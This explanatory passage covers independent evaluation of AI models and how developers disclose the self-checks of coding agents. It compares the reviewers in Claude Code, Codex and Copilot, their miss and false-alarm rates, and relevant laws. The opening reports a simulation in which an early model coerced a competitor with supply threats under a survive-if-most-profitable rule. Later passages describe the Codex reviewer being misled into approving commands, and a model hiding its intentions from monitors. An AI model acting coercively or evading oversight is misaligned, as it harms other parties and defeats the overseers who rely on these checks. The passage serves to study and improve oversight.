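An outside organisation can bring its own tests and has less interest in a favourable result. In one simulation by Andon Labs, an early version of Mythos Preview ran a vending-machine business against other Claude models. It was told to maximise its profits and that only the most profitable agent would be allowed to continue. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Neither Opus 4.6 nor Sonnet 4.6 did anything similar. Anthropic's own audit found that the final version had improved on nearly every measure of safety. Both results can be right because the versions and situations differed, but the outside test revealed a weakness that didn't show in the audit's averages.

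How much an evaluator can learn depends on its access. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten business days to run the model and see its reasoning. It ran a small number of tests but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. Any error in Anthropic's tests could therefore affect METR's conclusions.

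For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined its own use of the model with information from Anthropic. METR was not paid for either assessment. It wrote the first draft of each summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. Both assessments covered the model's ability to carry out AI research, not the safety of its behaviour, so they provide no independent check on the behavioural audit.

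Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer access for outside evaluators in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR employees now have access similar to that of the company's own staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

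In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

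For its November report on the pace of AI research at Anthropic, METR drew on much more internal information than it had for its assessment of Mythos 5.2. It estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). METR could hardly have estimated this just by running a model. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case.

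Embedded evaluators could in principle address the weaknesses in each of the four roles by inspecting the repairs to test software, running their own test situations, rescoring transcripts without a Claude judge, and comparing the published report with the internal evidence. Whether they do depends on the scope the developer agrees to and how much time they have. Six people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts either, so they will probably need help from models, preferably from a different company.

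## What developers publish about self-checking

An embedded evaluator can ask a company how its checks work. Customers and most researchers have only what the company publishes, which is usually incomplete. People use the word "gap" for three different problems with it:

| Gap | Example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| The check doesn't exist | Claude Code has a mode that turns off nearly all prompts and safety checks | Building a check |
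| The check exists, but the developer hasn't described it | A company reviews its agent's work internally and publishes nothing about it | Describing the check |
| The developer has described the check but not how often it fails | Cursor warns that the model reviewing its agent's commands errs in both directions, without giving rates | Measuring the errors and publishing the results |

If a developer doesn't mention a check, readers can't tell whether the developer doesn't run it or just hasn't documented it. Missing error rates are easier to overlook, because a detailed description of a check can look like evidence that it works. Anthropic, for example, has explained at length how one of its models reviews the company's own safety assessments, but not how many misleading statements that model would miss.

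### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documentation, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They didn't test how the agents behaved.

Eight of the fields concern safety, for a total of 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the entries in other fields. The share of empty safety entries was highest for platforms on which businesses build their own agents (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and chat agents (44%).

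Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards. (The Index gives the number as two in one passage but lists all four elsewhere.) The developers of 25 agents had published no results from internal safety tests, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but readers can still learn little about an agent from a full set of entries. Its entries for internal tests and their results both refer to the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5, which has a section on the misuse of agents. Tests of the model can't replace tests of the agent, because the same model can be safe with one set of tools and approval rules and dangerous with another.

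Staufer and colleagues use "None" when they confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they found no public information about it. A company that tests its agent every week but publishes nothing would get "None found". The count of 25 agents without published results therefore measures disclosure, and some of those agents may have been tested thoroughly.

The researchers tried to fill such gaps by sending companies their draft entries and giving them four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 search the web for mistakes in the entries, and a person verified every source it proposed.

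For business platforms, it may be unclear who could supply the missing information. A company that builds an agent on such a platform can add checks that the platform's developer never sees, and may not know which checks the platform or the underlying model already applies. Neither the company nor the developer could describe the whole system without information from the other.

### What the Index doesn't ask

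The appendix to the Index lists all 45 fields, and none asks whether an agent evaluates its own output. The closest are these:

- **User approval requirements:** which actions need a person's permission.
- **Execution monitoring:** how users can see what the agent is doing.
- **Technical guardrails:** what protects against harmful actions.
- **Internal safety evaluations:** what the developer tested and what it found.

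The Index could list a self-check under guardrails, where Claude Code's entry mentions classifiers that scan untrusted content for hidden instructions. But it has no field for what such a checker sees or how often it is wrong, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 30 agents check their own work. The Index also leaves out agents that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and its cut-off came before OpenAI released automated review of Codex's actions in April 2026.

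### A record for each self-check

The record below lists what an outsider would need to know to assess a self-check. It is this reference's proposal, not an existing standard.

| Entry | What the developer would state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The same model, another copy, a different model, a program or a person | Related checkers may miss the same errors |
| In what context | What the checker sees of the earlier work, and which outputs skip the check | Models rate work more favourably when it appears to be their own |
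| On what evidence | The output alone, or also test results, searches or scans | A checker that only rereads the output can repeat the original mistake |
| Miss rate on the system's own outputs | The share of wrong or dangerous outputs that pass | Tests on another model's outputs can hide a bias |
| False alarm rate | The share of good outputs that the checker rejects | A checker that rejects everything misses nothing |
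| Who can override | Who can reverse a verdict or turn off the check | A user may be able to undo a limit that an employer set |
| What happens after a failed check | Whether the agent retries, stops or asks a person | A block can lead to a safer attempt or to another hurried approval |
| What is logged | Which verdicts the system keeps, with their reasons | Nobody can count misses later without a record of approvals |

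Both rates should be reported with the number of cases, how the developer chose them, and the version of the checker. One product may have several checks, so each needs its own record. For example, Claude Code's auto mode judges whether a command is safe to run, not whether the resulting program is correct.

### Three agents compared

The record can be applied to three deployed coding agents. Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier review risky actions. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. When Codex needs to go beyond those limits, its Auto-review feature has a separate agent decide whether to allow it. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly called the coding agent, writes changes to a project and checks them before a person reviews them.

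The entries come from Anthropic's current documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review* as of May 2026, and GitHub's guide to the agent's risks as of April 2026. The error rates come from Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode and from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). "Missing" means that these sources don't give the information. Something marked "Missing" or "None found" may still exist.

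| Entry | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Stated: a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default | Stated: a separate Codex agent, using GPT-5.4 in April 2026 | Stated: Copilot code review and scanning programs. Missing: the reviewing model |
| In what context | Stated: the user's messages, the project's instructions and most of the agent's commands | Stated: a condensed transcript, including the agent's visible messages | Missing: whether the reviewer sees how the agent wrote the code |
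| On what evidence | Stated: mainly the command, without the results of earlier ones | Stated: results of earlier commands and, rarely, the reviewer's own read-only checks | Stated: security scans and a database of known vulnerabilities |
| Miss rate on its own outputs | Measured on an older version: 17% of 52 real actions | Measured only on synthetic cases: 9.7% of actions that went too far | Missing |
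| False alarm rate | Measured on an older version: 0.4% | Measured approximately: 0.9% of requests that users had approved | Missing |
| Who can override | Stated: the user, except where a rule is absolute | Stated: the user, for one retry that the reviewer can still refuse | Stated: administrators can turn off checks |
| What happens after a failed check | Stated: the agent looks for another way, and the user takes over after repeated blocks | Stated: the agent looks for another way, and its turn ends after repeated denials | Stated: the agent tries to fix the problem. Missing: what happens if it can't |
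| What is logged | Stated: most blocked actions | Stated: transcripts of the reviewer's sessions | Stated: the analysis and the agent's response, in a session log |

The two companies that measured their checkers made opposite choices about what to show them. Anthropic withholds the results of commands from its classifier, so hostile text in a file can't influence it directly. But without those results, the classifier can't check whether an agent found a job's number in a list or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can read the list, including any hostile text in it. During adversarial testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

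Copilot has the strongest outside evidence. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), Copilot also runs the project's own tests, and administrators can turn off individual checks, for instance if a scan takes too long. The checks being on by default therefore doesn't guarantee that they ran on a particular change, but a customer can confirm this in the session log.

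GitHub also requires a person to review and merge the agent's proposed changes, and the person who requested a change can't approve it. This is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since nothing enters the main project until somebody acts. Reviewers still need the missing error rates to know how far to trust a change that has passed the automated checks.

In Claude Code, Anthropic lets a developer add an exception that overrides some of an organisation's blocks, so an organisation that wants a fixed limit has to use a different kind of rule. A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which the classifier will enforce. But the software shortens long conversations, and if it removes that message, the limit can disappear.

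The logs also have gaps. When the classifier's answer is unreadable, or another safety system refuses its request, Claude Code blocks the action but doesn't add it to the list of denials. Blocking is the safer way to fail, but a user who counts the listed denials will underestimate how often the check failed.

### How to read the published error rates

The miss rates in the table, 17% for Claude Code and 9.7% for Codex, are hard to compare because Anthropic used dangerous actions from real sessions, while OpenAI used synthetic ones. Anthropic also tested its classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and it missed 5.7% of them. Its miss rate on the real actions was about three times as high, though the two tests also covered different kinds of action.

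OpenAI's results also depend on which cases count. Its reviewer missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections, in which text from a website or file is meant to take control of the agent, when the test covered three kinds of attack, and 9.8% when it also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the "misses" were reasonable decisions, and the rate partly reflects which cases the researchers counted as misses.

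The false alarm rates are also hard to compare. OpenAI's reviewer rejected 0.9% of the requests it received, but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions didn't need review. Anthropic's rate is 0.4%, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 10,000 test actions would normally skip the classifier, so it's unclear which OpenAI figure to compare it with. OpenAI also treated the user's approval as the correct answer, but Anthropic found in an experiment with professional testers that people approve many dangerous commands, so a user's approval isn't always right.

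A low miss rate covers only what reaches the checker. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which the agent asked the user | 3 |

The user was interrupted three times, rather than the 720 times manual approval would have required, but the reviewer never saw 93% of the actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless, and recommend other forms of monitoring for that risk.

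Published rates also go out of date. Anthropic measured the 17% and 0.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, but the default is now Sonnet 5. The rules have also changed. The earlier version blocked an agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, which usually holds its official version, but the current one normally allows it. The earlier version also ended the run after repeated blocks if no user was present. Now the agent can keep working without the blocked action. The newer classifier may well be better, but the old figures don't measure it. The later experiment with testers found a miss rate of 11%, but for commands the researchers had planted, not for the agent's own.

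Suppose a developer did publish current rates, with 10% of dangerous actions missed and 1% of harmless ones blocked. A customer could combine them with an estimate of how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If 1 in every 1,000 reviewed actions is dangerous, then out of 100,000 the checker lets through 10 of the 100 dangerous ones. It also blocks 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start to override them by habit, which would make the checker less effective.

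Some developers publish the effect of a check on the final result instead of its error rates. Google's coding agent Jules had a critic that read each finished patch in a single pass, without tools, and returned it to the agent if it found a problem. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) described how the critic worked but gave no error rates. Google later added a second critic for plans that would go ahead without human approval, and *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) reported "a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates".

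That figure is more useful than a description alone, because customers care about failed tasks. But it is ambiguous. If 40 of every 100 tasks failed before, the number could have fallen to about 36 if Google meant a relative reduction, or to 30.5 if it meant percentage points. The figure also doesn't show how many bad plans the critic approved. Customers may never find out, because Google announced in October 2026 that it would close Jules and merge it into another product, Antigravity (Europa Press, *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules*, 2026).

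### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and three American state laws require some documentation. The requirements depend on what a system is used for or how large its developer is, not on whether the system checks its own work.

| Law | Whom or what it covers | Relevant duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Listed uses such as hiring, education and credit, and AI in some regulated products | Technical documentation, automatic logs, stated accuracy and human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
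| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models, the most capable general models | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, plus an annual independent audit | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

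*The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes the amendment that delayed the European dates. The rules for high-risk systems come closest to the proposed record. Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Other articles require logs and a statement of the system's accuracy.

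These rules wouldn't normally apply to a coding agent, though they would to one that ranks job applicants. Even then, the stated accuracy covers the whole system, so a developer could include a self-check without saying how often it fails. The technical documentation is for regulators, and the instructions are for the organisations that use the system, so the public may see neither.

The Act also requires oversight to be effective, and an "approve" button alone doesn't guarantee that. An organisation could use results from the planted-error tests that Mitchell and colleagues suggest as evidence that its oversight works.

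The state laws focus on catastrophic risks, so they usually wouldn't cover a classifier that lets an agent delete one customer's database. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. A company that relies on one model to monitor another therefore has to explain how it manages that risk, but it can do so without publishing the monitor's miss rate. The Paypers' summary of the New York law, *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), doesn't mention a duty to publish miss rates either.

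Illinois may go further in practice. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If a developer's safety framework relies on automated checks, an auditor could ask for their error rates and the cases behind them. It is less certain how much of the answer would become public, and the first audits aren't due until 2028.
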